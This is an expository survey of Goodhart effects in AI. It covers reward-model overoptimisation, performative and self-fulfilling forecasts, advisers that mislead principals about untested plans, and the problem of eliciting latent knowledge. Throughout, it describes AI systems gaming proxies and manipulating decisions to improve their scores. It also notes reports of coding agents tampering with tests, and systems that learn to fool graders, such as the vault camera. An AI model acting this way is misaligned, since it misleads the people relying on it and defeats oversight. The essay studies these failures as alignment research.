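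This matters for forecasting even though Brier loss can't go below zero. A forecaster who wrecks the bridge to be sure of her answer lowers her expected loss by at most 0.25, but the company may lose its crossing for years. The discrepancy between her score and the company's goal is then enormous, because the goal's value has fallen so far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that a measure with no extreme values can still have a heavy-tailed discrepancy if the goal's value can fall very low. They call this discussion somewhat speculative, since their theorems about independent errors don't apply to it.

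They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. They choose among versions of the system using a measure that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random versions, the measure and the true goal correlate at 0.8. The best version scores 56,539 on the true goal, but the version with the highest measure scores 986. Testing on fixed data would miss this sort of failure, because the system changes its users only after deployment.

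Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normal and may be correlated. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal approaches

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The denominator is the variance of the measure, and a + c is the covariance between measure and goal. So if the measure has a positive correlation with the goal to begin with, selecting harder keeps raising the goal. Dependence changes only how fast it rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart: the correlation among the top cases fades to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum.

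In their second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error has a power-law tail whose large values mostly occur when the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. A lighter tail makes the fall faster here, because when large errors are rarer, it takes an even lower goal to produce one. If the error's density falls as x^−3, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by about four, and if it falls as x^−4, by about eight. To judge how much danger it is in, a company therefore needs to know which cases the large errors come from as well as how heavy the tail is.

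The two papers use different labels. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases where the goal goes to its minimum, and "weak" for cases where it stays below some ceiling. They therefore call the independent power-law case weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong.

### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this effect date from 2022 and concern reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model, a proxy for people's judgement, rates highly.

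In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people about every answer would have been expensive. This "gold standard" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked how the gold standard model scored the language model's answers.

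They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new distribution of answers with the old one. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.8 at n = 5 and 3.6 at n = 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score was

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Each method has its own values of α and β. The first term is the gain from the proxy, and the second is the loss from overoptimisation. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the other formula, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

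Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could move further from its starting point before its gold score peaked. Training the reward model on more data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during training affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

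These results support the idea of a safe range, at least in that set-up. But Gao and colleagues pointed out that their gold standard was a model, so the experiment could not capture any gap between what human labellers choose and what people want. They also did not expect adversarial effects, because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might break down once models could. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions reports that coding agents have since begun to tamper with their tests.

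Later theoretical work casts doubt on KL divergence as the quantity to limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an earlier proof that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. Such a policy can behave normally almost all the time while giving a tiny extra probability to answers with extremely high proxy scores. Gao and colleagues had already noted that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning used much more of it than best-of-n to reach similar results.

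Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different limit in 2025. They start from a reference policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and penalise the chi-squared divergence (χ²) between what the new policy does and what the reference does. This divergence grows steeply when the new policy often does things that the reference rarely did. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the idea by training against the worst true reward that is consistent with a known correlation r. They prove that

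improvement in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the gain in proxy reward and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. In tests on five simulated environments, they report better worst-case results than the earlier method gave.

For the briefings, with the model's ordinary output as the reference, the formula gives a guaranteed improvement that is positive up to n = 18 and negative from n = 19. Selection stops being worthwhile at exactly the same point. The match is exact because there are only three kinds of briefing; in a more complex setting, the guarantee would usually understate the true improvement. So a company that knew r could work out a safe limit for n without seeing the true quality of the briefings it selected.

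### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens if nobody limits the optimisation pressure. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, such as payment by Brier loss, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

In Marklund and colleagues' account, the danger comes from an agent's competence. They compare two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the goal will mostly be useless. A robot with random controls, for example, will fall over and lie there. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to the goal could rearrange everything in ways nobody wants. They assume that the second agent does far worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between their two outcomes.

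Their main theorem is that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

D / p

bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the *attainability* of outcomes: the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is larger when an unrelated objective would lead to worse results compared with the threshold, and it roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome. The division by p arises because a safe outcome is of no use if the agent can't reach it. The designer has to supply further safe outcomes until one of them is attainable, which takes about 1/p of them.

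Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on D and p. Values run from −1 to 1 in the model. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the figure in the formula for an unrelated objective is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme numbers in mind. In their example of an agent that maintains an electricity provider's software, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. Their figures are illustrative, and without measurements of D and p it is hard to say how close any real system comes to them.

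The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about similar ones. This is unrealistic, and a second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same value. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would stay large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if one group were both broad and nearly always attainable, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits in the example above. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether such groups exist, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

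Two further assumptions limit the result. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never corrects it, and the agent then maximises that proxy with full knowledge of the environment. Many AI systems stop learning before deployment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are not explicitly maximising anything once deployed, and leave open when they are safe.

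They then show that weaker optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful, a result they call *Goldilocks' law*. The agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, and a parameter λ controls how far it may move from them in pursuit of the proxy. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero will let the agent do better than it did at the start. This requires only that some starting policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that a little information can steer the agent towards the better ones.

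The result is weaker than its name might suggest, because it shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist but not how to find them or how large the gain would be. It also doesn't guarantee that the company's own proxy is suitable. If a proxy ranked the starting policies in the wrong order, even gentle optimisation would do harm.

### What a limit costs and where to put it

For the briefings, setting a limit loses little quality. Stopping at four gives a quality of 0.84, while a judge who could see true quality would get close to 0.9 by choosing from many. A limit loses more when most of the value lies in unusual results. Marklund and colleagues note that the promise of very advanced AI is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that constraining its capabilities also limits its value.

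Limits on optimisation pressure also fail to distinguish honest ways of raising a score from dishonest ones. A rule that a forecaster must stay close to her usual behaviour restricts extra reading as well as sabotage. It may even restrict the reading more, because reading changes what she does every day, while she needs to damage the bearing only once.

The company could instead keep renewing the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that if people supply fresh feedback in k rounds, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up across rounds. This recovers some of the score lost to overoptimisation, but the company has to pay for new human judgements in every round.

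*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation will lead to collapse. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, they say, developers can't distinguish them from gaps that lead to collapse. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

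This seems too strong as a general claim, since Gao and colleagues did predict the curve from 1,000 samples to 60,000. But they could check the gold score at any time, and a company that could do that would have little need for a proxy. Maier and colleagues have a good point about cases where the gold score isn't available, although it also makes their own proposal harder to carry out. If nobody knows where the breaking point is, it is hard to say where to set the limit, except well short of anything that looks dangerous.

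One could try to find the limit by checking a sample. Suppose the haulage company pays an expert to judge the true quality of 50 ordinary briefings. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of them is padded. In that case the company would see only careful briefings with high scores and sloppy ones with low scores, and would calculate a correlation of exactly 1. With r = 1, Liu and colleagues' formula puts no limit on n. Their proof requires that the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes did, but the company could not know that its sample had left something out.

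A larger sample helps. If the expert checked 3,000 briefings and found none padded, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 briefings overall were padded. If so, choosing the best of ten would produce a padded one less than 1 per cent of the time. As a rule, the company should check many more briefings than it lets the program choose from.

This works because best-of-n only picks from what the model would have written anyway. But a forecaster who thinks about how to improve her score can work out that damaging the bearing would help, without having to come across the idea by chance. A record of 3,000 honest forecasts would not put an upper limit on the probability that she does it next time.

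## The case that an accuracy maximiser will steer events and decisions

The forecaster needed access to the bridge to damage the bearing, but she could also change events just by answering questions, because people act on forecasts. In Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine solely to make predictions. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and stocks fall. Either prediction would come true, so the machine can get a good score by choosing a self-fulfilling prediction, and a better one by choosing predictions that make the world more predictable.

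A story can't show that real systems behave like this, but the argument behind this one doesn't depend on its details. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which falls as p approaches 0 or 1. If people act on the forecast, the forecast changes p. A system that chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, including the answer's own effects, will therefore give up some accuracy whenever this makes the event predictable enough to lower its expected loss overall. It can do this without a desire for power or any means of acting on the world except its answers.

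### When a forecast changes the odds

Suppose the city publishes the forecast for the bridge, and subcontractors use it to decide where to send their crews. They prefer jobs that look likely to finish on time, so a confident forecast brings more workers to the bridge and makes it likelier to reopen. This is a performative prediction, because making it changes the probability of the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models such influence as a weighted average. If the event would otherwise have probability p and the forecaster reports r, its probability becomes

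q = αr + (1 − α)p.

The number α measures her influence. If α is 0, her report has no effect on the probability, and if α is 1, the probability becomes whatever she reports.

A *fixed point* is a report that equals the probability of the event once the forecaster has made the report, so that r = q. It is the honest answer here because anyone who believes the report is then right about the probability. If α is below 1, the only fixed point is r = p, so when p = 0.6 the honest report is 0.6 however much influence she has.

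Her expected loss is still a penalty for inaccuracy, (r − q)², plus the uncertainty of the event, q(1 − q), but her report now affects both terms.

If p = 0.6 and α = 0.3, reporting 0.6 gives her an expected loss of 0.24. If she reports 0.61, a few more crews turn up and the probability rises to 0.603. Her report is now off by 0.007, which adds 0.000049 to her expected loss. But the event has also become slightly more predictable, which reduces her expected loss by about 0.0006, or twelve times as much. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the reduction grows roughly in proportion to it, so a small exaggeration lowers her expected loss overall.

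As she exaggerates further, the penalty catches up. Without audits, and with α below 0.5, Chan's formula for her best report is

r = p + α(2p − 1) / (2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. Here it gives 0.6 + 0.06/0.8 = 0.675. The probability of reopening becomes 0.6225, so she overstates it by about five percentage points.

With α = 0.6 the loss curve bends the other way, so the best report is either 0 or 1. Reporting 1 raises the probability to 0.84 and gives her an expected loss of 0.16.

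| Influence (α) | Honest report | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected loss of best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.238 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

In these cases she pushes the event in the direction the city wants, but only because it was already more likely than not. If p had been 0.4, she would have pushed it down by the same amount. With α = 0.6 and p = 0.6, she could announce that reopening was impossible, which would cut its probability to 0.24 and give her an expected loss of 0.24, the same as an honest report.

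Chan's second model covers predictions that undermine themselves, as when voters stay at home because their candidate looks certain to win. The closer the report is to 0 or 1, the closer the event's probability moves to 0.5. Suppose a candidate would have a 0.9 chance of winning if no forecast discouraged anyone from voting. In Chan's model, the fixed point, where the report equals the resulting chance, is about 0.78. But a forecaster minimising Brier loss would deliberately report about 0.70, understating the candidate's resulting chance of 0.83 to keep the result more predictable.

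Chan also lets the principal audit the forecaster and fine her for misreporting. A larger fine brings her best report closer to p, but under a strictly proper rule no fine makes p itself her best report unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1.

### How far the best report can be from an honest one

A weighted average is a simple model, and a better scoring rule might keep the forecaster honest. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine the general case, in which the probability can depend on the report in any way. They call a report *performatively optimal* if it has the best expected score after accounting for its effect on the probability.

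They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in general. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation in which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores better. In their construction, changing the report always moves the probability by less than the change itself, so the problem can arise even when predictions don't amplify themselves.

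Such cases are also typical. If the function relating the report to the event's probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal. An honest report can be optimal only if a small change to it would gain nothing by making the event more predictable. In Chan's first model this happens at p = 0.5, where the event is as likely to be pushed one way as the other. Such exact coincidences have zero probability under a random draw.

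This undermines an otherwise attractive safety plan, in which a principal asks a powerful system only questions that have a single fixed point, after checking that the fixed point is harmless. For the bridge, the only fixed point is 0.6, which would be harmless to report. But a system that maximises its score reports 0.675, or reports certainty if its influence is strong enough. The plan works only if something other than the score makes the system report fixed points.

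Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how large the error can be. Suppose that changing the report by some amount moves the probability by at most α times that amount. For a yes-or-no event under Brier loss, the best report r then satisfies

|r − q| ≤ α × |r − 0.5|.

With α = 0.3 and r = 0.675, the limit is 0.0525, which equals the forecaster's error. If α is below 1, the best report is also within α/(1 − α) × |r − 0.5| of the fixed point. In this example that bound is 0.075, which equals the actual distance.

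Even fairly weak influence allows a large error. If α is 0.25 and the bridge would otherwise have a five in six chance of reopening, the forecaster gets her best expected score by saying it is certain to reopen. The real chance is then 0.875, so the bridge stays closed one time in eight.

At the other extreme, strong influence can make a forecast accurate while distorting events more. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.95, she reports 1 and the probability becomes 0.98. She has moved the probability by 38 percentage points, but because her report is off by only two, anyone who judged the danger by her errors would conclude that she had become more trustworthy.

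Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible answers and random linear relations between reports and probabilities, to see how large the errors might be with more outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the average straight-line distance from the best report was 0.10 to the resulting list of probabilities and 0.15 to the fixed point. These averages are unreliable as estimates for real forecasts, since nobody knows whether real influence resembles a random matrix, but they suggest that the two-outcome examples are not rare exceptions.

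For yes-or-no questions, a principal who knows a limit on α can in theory choose a proper rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but such a rule punishes misreports very unevenly. With α at most 0.3 and errors below 0.01, an exponential rule of the kind Oesterheld and colleagues use would penalise a small misreport about 150 times as heavily at a true probability of 2/3 as at 1/2. They prove that every rule with this sort of guarantee has an imbalance that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Training on such a rule might give a system little incentive to be accurate near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

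### Choosing among prophecies

Sometimes there are several fixed points, and then even an honest forecaster has a choice to make. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a report of r, the probability of a run is

q = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

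The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper prints 0.1, most readers leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 0.1. If it prints 0.9, they panic and the chance is 0.9. Both reports are honest and have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the score gives the system no reason to prefer 0.1, which would probably save the bank.

A system free to misreport will announce that the bank is certain to fail, because this makes a run likely and gives the system its lowest expected loss. According to the formula, a report of 1 makes the probability 0.946 and the expected loss 0.054. The best report that keeps a run unlikely is about 0.03, with an expected loss of about 0.078.

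That preference comes entirely from the shape of the readers' reaction curve. If the curve were reversed, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the best report would be 0 and the bank would probably survive. Neither calculation includes the harm a run would do to depositors.

Restricting the system to honest reports wouldn't remove the problem. For a yes-or-no event, any strictly proper rule gives its best expected score at either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the choice of scoring rule can decide which future the system prefers. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, discuss what this means for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. To make an oracle choose the fixed point that is better for people, somebody would have to specify what is better for people, and building an oracle was attractive partly because it would avoid that task.

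They also worry about how far the preference for predictability could go, because human life is fairly chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under an AI system's control. The incentive could push a system towards such worlds if nothing limits its influence. We can infer much less from this about what a system could achieve through its answers alone, and the bank example is a better guide to the kind of harm that would come first.

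A self-fulfilling prophecy is also hard to catch. Because the prediction comes true, neither people nor machines get a signal that anything went wrong, so nobody corrects the mistake. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that this makes such prophecies distinctively troubling, apart from any harm in the outcome. They trace the term to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1948 defined it as a false view of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the view true.

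In a well-known experiment at an elementary school they called Oak School, researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had identified these children as likely to make remarkable intellectual gains over the next eight months. When the researchers tested everyone again, the chosen children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. Later reviewers have warned against exaggerating the size of such effects. The predictions had contained no information about the children, but a scoring rule would have credited the predictions with some skill.

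Predictive policing can produce a similar result when only the officers change their behaviour. A program predicts a lot of crime in an area, so the police send more patrols there, and the patrols record offences they would otherwise have missed. The recorded crime rate then supports the forecast even if the underlying rate hasn't changed.

The forecaster who exaggerates about the bridge is easier to catch than any of these, because her forecast isn't at a fixed point. When she gives an event a probability of 0.675, it happens only about 62 per cent of the time. But the principal would need roughly 340 similar questions to distinguish this gap from chance. It would then know how to interpret her forecasts, but not that they had been changing the events.

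### Advice about actions

The haulage company could try to avoid this by asking what would happen under each of its options. Suppose it has to deliver a transformer by 1 June. Plan A takes the transformer over the bridge and succeeds with probability 0.7. Plan B takes it upriver on an old barge and succeeds with probability 0.05. The company asks an adviser for both probabilities and follows the plan to which the adviser gives the higher one.

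*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains the appeal of such *conditional predictions*. A forecast influences events through what people do in response to it, so a forecast that already specifies the response has no influence left. This works only if the options are specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks a predictor about nearby restaurants but not particular dishes, so the predictor could still steer the professor towards the cheap option on the menu by forecasting a disappointing lunch.

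Even if the options are perfectly specified, the adviser can influence which one the company takes. The company can check only her forecast for that option, since it never finds out what would have happened under the other. If it pays her by Brier loss, it has to base her pay on that forecast.

If she is honest, the company follows plan A and her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose she instead gives plan A a 0.01 chance of success and truthfully gives plan B a 0.05 chance. The company then puts its transformer on the barge. Her expected loss falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than a quarter of what it would be if she were honest, while the company's chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.05.

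The adviser lied only about plan A, and nobody will ever test that forecast because the company chose plan B. Her forecast for plan B was accurate, and if she does this every month, her record on the plans the company follows will be perfectly calibrated. Checking past forecasts against outcomes would, given enough questions, catch the forecaster who exaggerates about the bridge, but not the adviser.

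With two options, she has a reason to lie exactly when their probabilities of success add up to less than 1. She prefers the option whose probability is further from 0.5, the company prefers the one with the higher probability, and only below that total are these different options. If plan B had a 0.4 chance of success, she would have no reason to lie, because plan A would be both the better plan and the more predictable one. She has most reason to mislead the company when its prospects are poor, which may also be when it most needs advice.

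In a case as stark as this, the company would probably soon notice that everything it tries fails. But the adviser could point out that she had predicted the failures and had warned that the alternatives were worse. If the company sacked her anyway, it would be judging her by results, not by accuracy. Milder cases would be harder to notice. With success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.4, lying lowers her expected loss only from 0.2475 to 0.24, but it reduces the company's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

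Othman and Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells, one action gives the principal a 0.5 chance of the outcome it wants and the other a 0.25 chance. Under the logarithmic score, an honest adviser has an expected loss of about 0.69. If she instead claims the better action has only a 0.2 chance, the principal takes the worse one, and her expected loss falls to about 0.56.

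They proved that every symmetric scoring rule has this problem. A scoring rule is *symmetric* if swapping the names of the outcomes doesn't change the scores. Brier loss is symmetric because it rewards a correct forecast of failure exactly as much as an equally confident and correct forecast of success. If a principal consults one adviser and always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule can ensure both that the adviser is honest about the best action and that the principal takes it. A symmetric rule that is strictly proper, and so gives the adviser a reason to report accurately, must also favour actions with predictable outcomes.

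An asymmetric rule could reward success more than failure. That might be reasonable for one transformer, where everyone agrees what success means. But if the outcomes differ in many ways that people care about, the principal would have to specify how good each one is. Hudson points out that specifying values is a notoriously hard part of aligning AI systems, and that a symmetric rule makes it unnecessary.

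Hudson's own impossibility result extends the argument to several advisers. A symmetric rule can produce honest advice and the best choice of action only if it is *zero-sum*, so that whatever one adviser gains the others lose. This suggests a zero-sum rule as a remedy, but ordinary accuracy scores aren't zero-sum, so a principal who rewards accuracy is very unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for conditional forecasts that may influence the choice of action in any way. If the principal applies an ordinary scoring rule to the forecast for the action taken, the rule can be proper in general only if it is constant, meaning that it gives every report the same score. They avoid this result by restricting how the principal decides, or by letting it use more information to calculate the score.

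Hudson also tested what happens when training rewards this kind of influence. In a small simulation, a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated principal with random preferences tended to choose the actions whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson trained a model to predict the outcome of the chosen action, and let training adjust the forecasts according to their effect on the choice.

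The model became very accurate about the actions the principal took, more so than models Hudson trained with methods meant to prevent manipulation. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. At about that point the principal's results stopped improving, while those of principals with the other models kept improving. Errors compounded during training because the model could lower its loss by steering the principal away from any action it forecast poorly. Training then put little pressure on the model to correct that forecast.

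Hudson's experiment shows that a simple learning process can find the adviser's lie. But because Hudson built the influence into the training, we can't tell from the experiment how often a system would learn to use its influence under ordinary training.

### Whether answers have enough influence

A sceptic could accept the mathematics and still doubt that it matters. Most forecasts barely affect the events they are about, and a system that can only answer questions can't damage bearings or hire crews.

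For many public forecasts, a forecaster with limited time and modest influence would do better to spend the time on research than on misreporting. In Chan's first model, when the forecaster's best report is below 1, the most she can gain by misreporting is α²(2p − 1)² / (4 − 8α). With p = 0.6, this is about one millionth at α = 0.01 and only about 0.002 at α = 0.3. Reading the engineer's report before forecasting gained her 0.04, about 18 times the α = 0.3 figure.

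But if the company always follows the plan its adviser rates higher, she controls the decision completely, even if she could do little to the bridge. The company can't reduce her influence much without losing the benefit of her advice, because it asked for that advice in order to act on it. The lie about plan A saves her 0.1625, about 70 times what the forecaster saves by exaggerating with α = 0.3.

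A system's influence also tends to grow with its success. King and Mertens list reasons why people treat a prediction as credible, including the predictor's reputation, the fact that others rely on it, and procedures that require its use. A system with a good record is likely to acquire all of these. It could therefore show almost no influence in a trial, when few people have heard of it, and have a great deal two years later. Its owners would probably see the growing trust as a sign of success, with some justification.

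The size of α also matters less near a tipping point. In the bank example, a forecast of 0.5 leads to a 0.476 chance of a run, and a forecast of 0.7 leads to a 0.718 chance. If people's withdrawals then affect the next forecast, a modest difference at the start could decide whether the chance of a run settles near 0.1 or 0.9.

### Systems that do not model their own effect

The argument so far also assumes that the system knows how its reports affect events. Oesterheld and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, although the principal in their model doesn't know how the reports affect events. An actual system might model the bridge, the crews and the weather very well without knowing that anyone reads its forecasts. It would then report 0.6 because it would treat the probability as fixed.

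Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores the effects of its answers and *consequence-aware* if it takes them into account. They argue that training on historical data can't determine which kind a developer gets. None of the past events depended on the system's own answers, so both kinds would make the same predictions and receive the same scores. They would differ only after deployment, when people start to act on the answers. Rubi and Johannes think a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, but they offer no measurements.

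Hudson lists several ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to. It might search through possible answers and compare their expected scores. It might learn from historical data and then generalise to a setting where it knows it has influence. Developers might also produce it by a process other than the usual small adjustments, such as training many variants and keeping those that do best. Competition between companies could have a similar effect if customers keep buying from whichever forecaster has the best record.

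Detailed self-knowledge may not be necessary either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that models most of the world, itself included, only roughly, and suggests that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough to produce self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank example, this might happen if a system has learned that forecasts in a certain newspaper nearly always come true, and someone asks it what the newspaper will print. The system would look for a number that would come true if printed, such as 0.1 or 0.9, even if it had not learned that the newspaper prints the system's answer.

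Selection can favour a forecaster who steers events even if she doesn't know she is doing it. Two forecasters might each answer 100 questions like the one about the bridge, with p = 0.6 and α = 0.6. One always reports 0.6. The other habitually rounds every probability above 0.5 up to 1 and has never considered whether anyone reads her forecasts. Her average loss will be about 0.16, against 0.24 for the honest forecaster, and she will have the better record more than 95 times out of 100. A company that renews the contract of whoever scores best will keep her instead of the honest forecaster.

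This happens only if the company scores them on events that their own forecasts influenced. On 100 questions that had already been settled, the same habit would give her an average loss of 0.4, and she would lose her job.

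## The case that a trained system may learn to satisfy its graders

Anyone can check a forecast about the bridge on 1 June by going to look. The haulage company would also like to ask many questions that can never be checked this way, such as whether the old bearing was already cracked when the contractor scrapped it, or whether plan B would have worked. These are *latent variables*, facts that the person asking or grading cannot observe directly. If the company trains a system to answer such questions, it has to score the answers by what a grader thinks. The system can then score well by working out what the grader will accept.

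A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent a system from learning to satisfy its graders, because it rewards the system for reporting its honest belief about whatever is scored as the outcome. Suppose the system gives a bearing a 0.2 chance of being sound but a 0.9 chance of passing inspection, and its forecast is scored against the inspector's verdict. If it reports 0.2, its expected Brier loss is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58. If it reports 0.9, its expected loss is 0.09, so it scores better by forecasting the verdict than by forecasting whether the bearing is sound.

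### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and a model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for the actions that should get the best judgement.

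Some of those actions keep thieves out, while others let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. Both produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate them equally highly. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but a capable enough system might get round those too. They would also rather avoid a world where people need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

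The predictor's internal calculations must in some sense represent that the diamond has gone, because otherwise it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. The owners could therefore add a *reporter*, which reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on easy cases, in which a weaker system runs the vault and people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard ones.

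Two different reporters would do well in this training. An *honest reporter* translates the predictor's information into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, for example, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault or in a robber's bag. A *grader-simulator* instead reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. (Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator.) Both report that the diamond is gone if a person would notice the theft, but only the honest reporter does so if the video would fool a person.

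### Why better grading may not separate them

Suppose the owners train a system on 1,000 questions and the graders get every one right. An honest reporter that knows the truth and a grader-simulator that predicts the graders' answers can both achieve a Brier loss of zero. If the graders instead get ten wrong in a way that the system can predict, as an inspector might always miss cracks under fresh paint, the honest reporter loses 1 on each of those questions, for an average loss of 0.01. The grader-simulator copies the mistakes and keeps its loss at zero. Correcting every grading error therefore only makes the two losses equal, and human graders make many errors, which models have learned to exploit in some experiments.

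Christiano and colleagues look for training data on which the honest reporter would get the higher score. They treat this as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for a plausible case where it fails.

The first proposal is to have a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then record what she did, so that the correct answers are known. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, an onlooker who checks only three may miss the one she exploits. A reporter that imitates this onlooker will then get the question wrong, but a reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks all 100 will get it right. The second reporter fails only later, when the vault's system exploits some property of transistors that no person understands.

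The owners could respond by having AI assistants teach people about transistors. But training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. A third proposal is to search directly for the way of thinking about the world that would let people predict the videos best. That way of thinking might not use the concept of a diamond, though, and then it is unclear how people could use it to say where the diamond is.

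Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough in the worst case. Something else has to make training favor the honest reporter when both reporters score the same, and the additions they tried also had counterexamples. They reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail, and they do not claim that training would usually produce a grader-simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that the easiest way for a reporter to answer is to translate information already in the predictor.

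### A theorem about perfect feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using *causal influence diagrams*, which map what affects what. Circles represent facts about the world, squares represent an agent's decisions, and diamonds represent the score the agent tries to raise. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

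The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather after reading a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, so in the diagram arrows run from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the system's answer. No arrow runs from sunshine to the score, because the developers have no measurement of sunshine and can't reward the system for getting it right.

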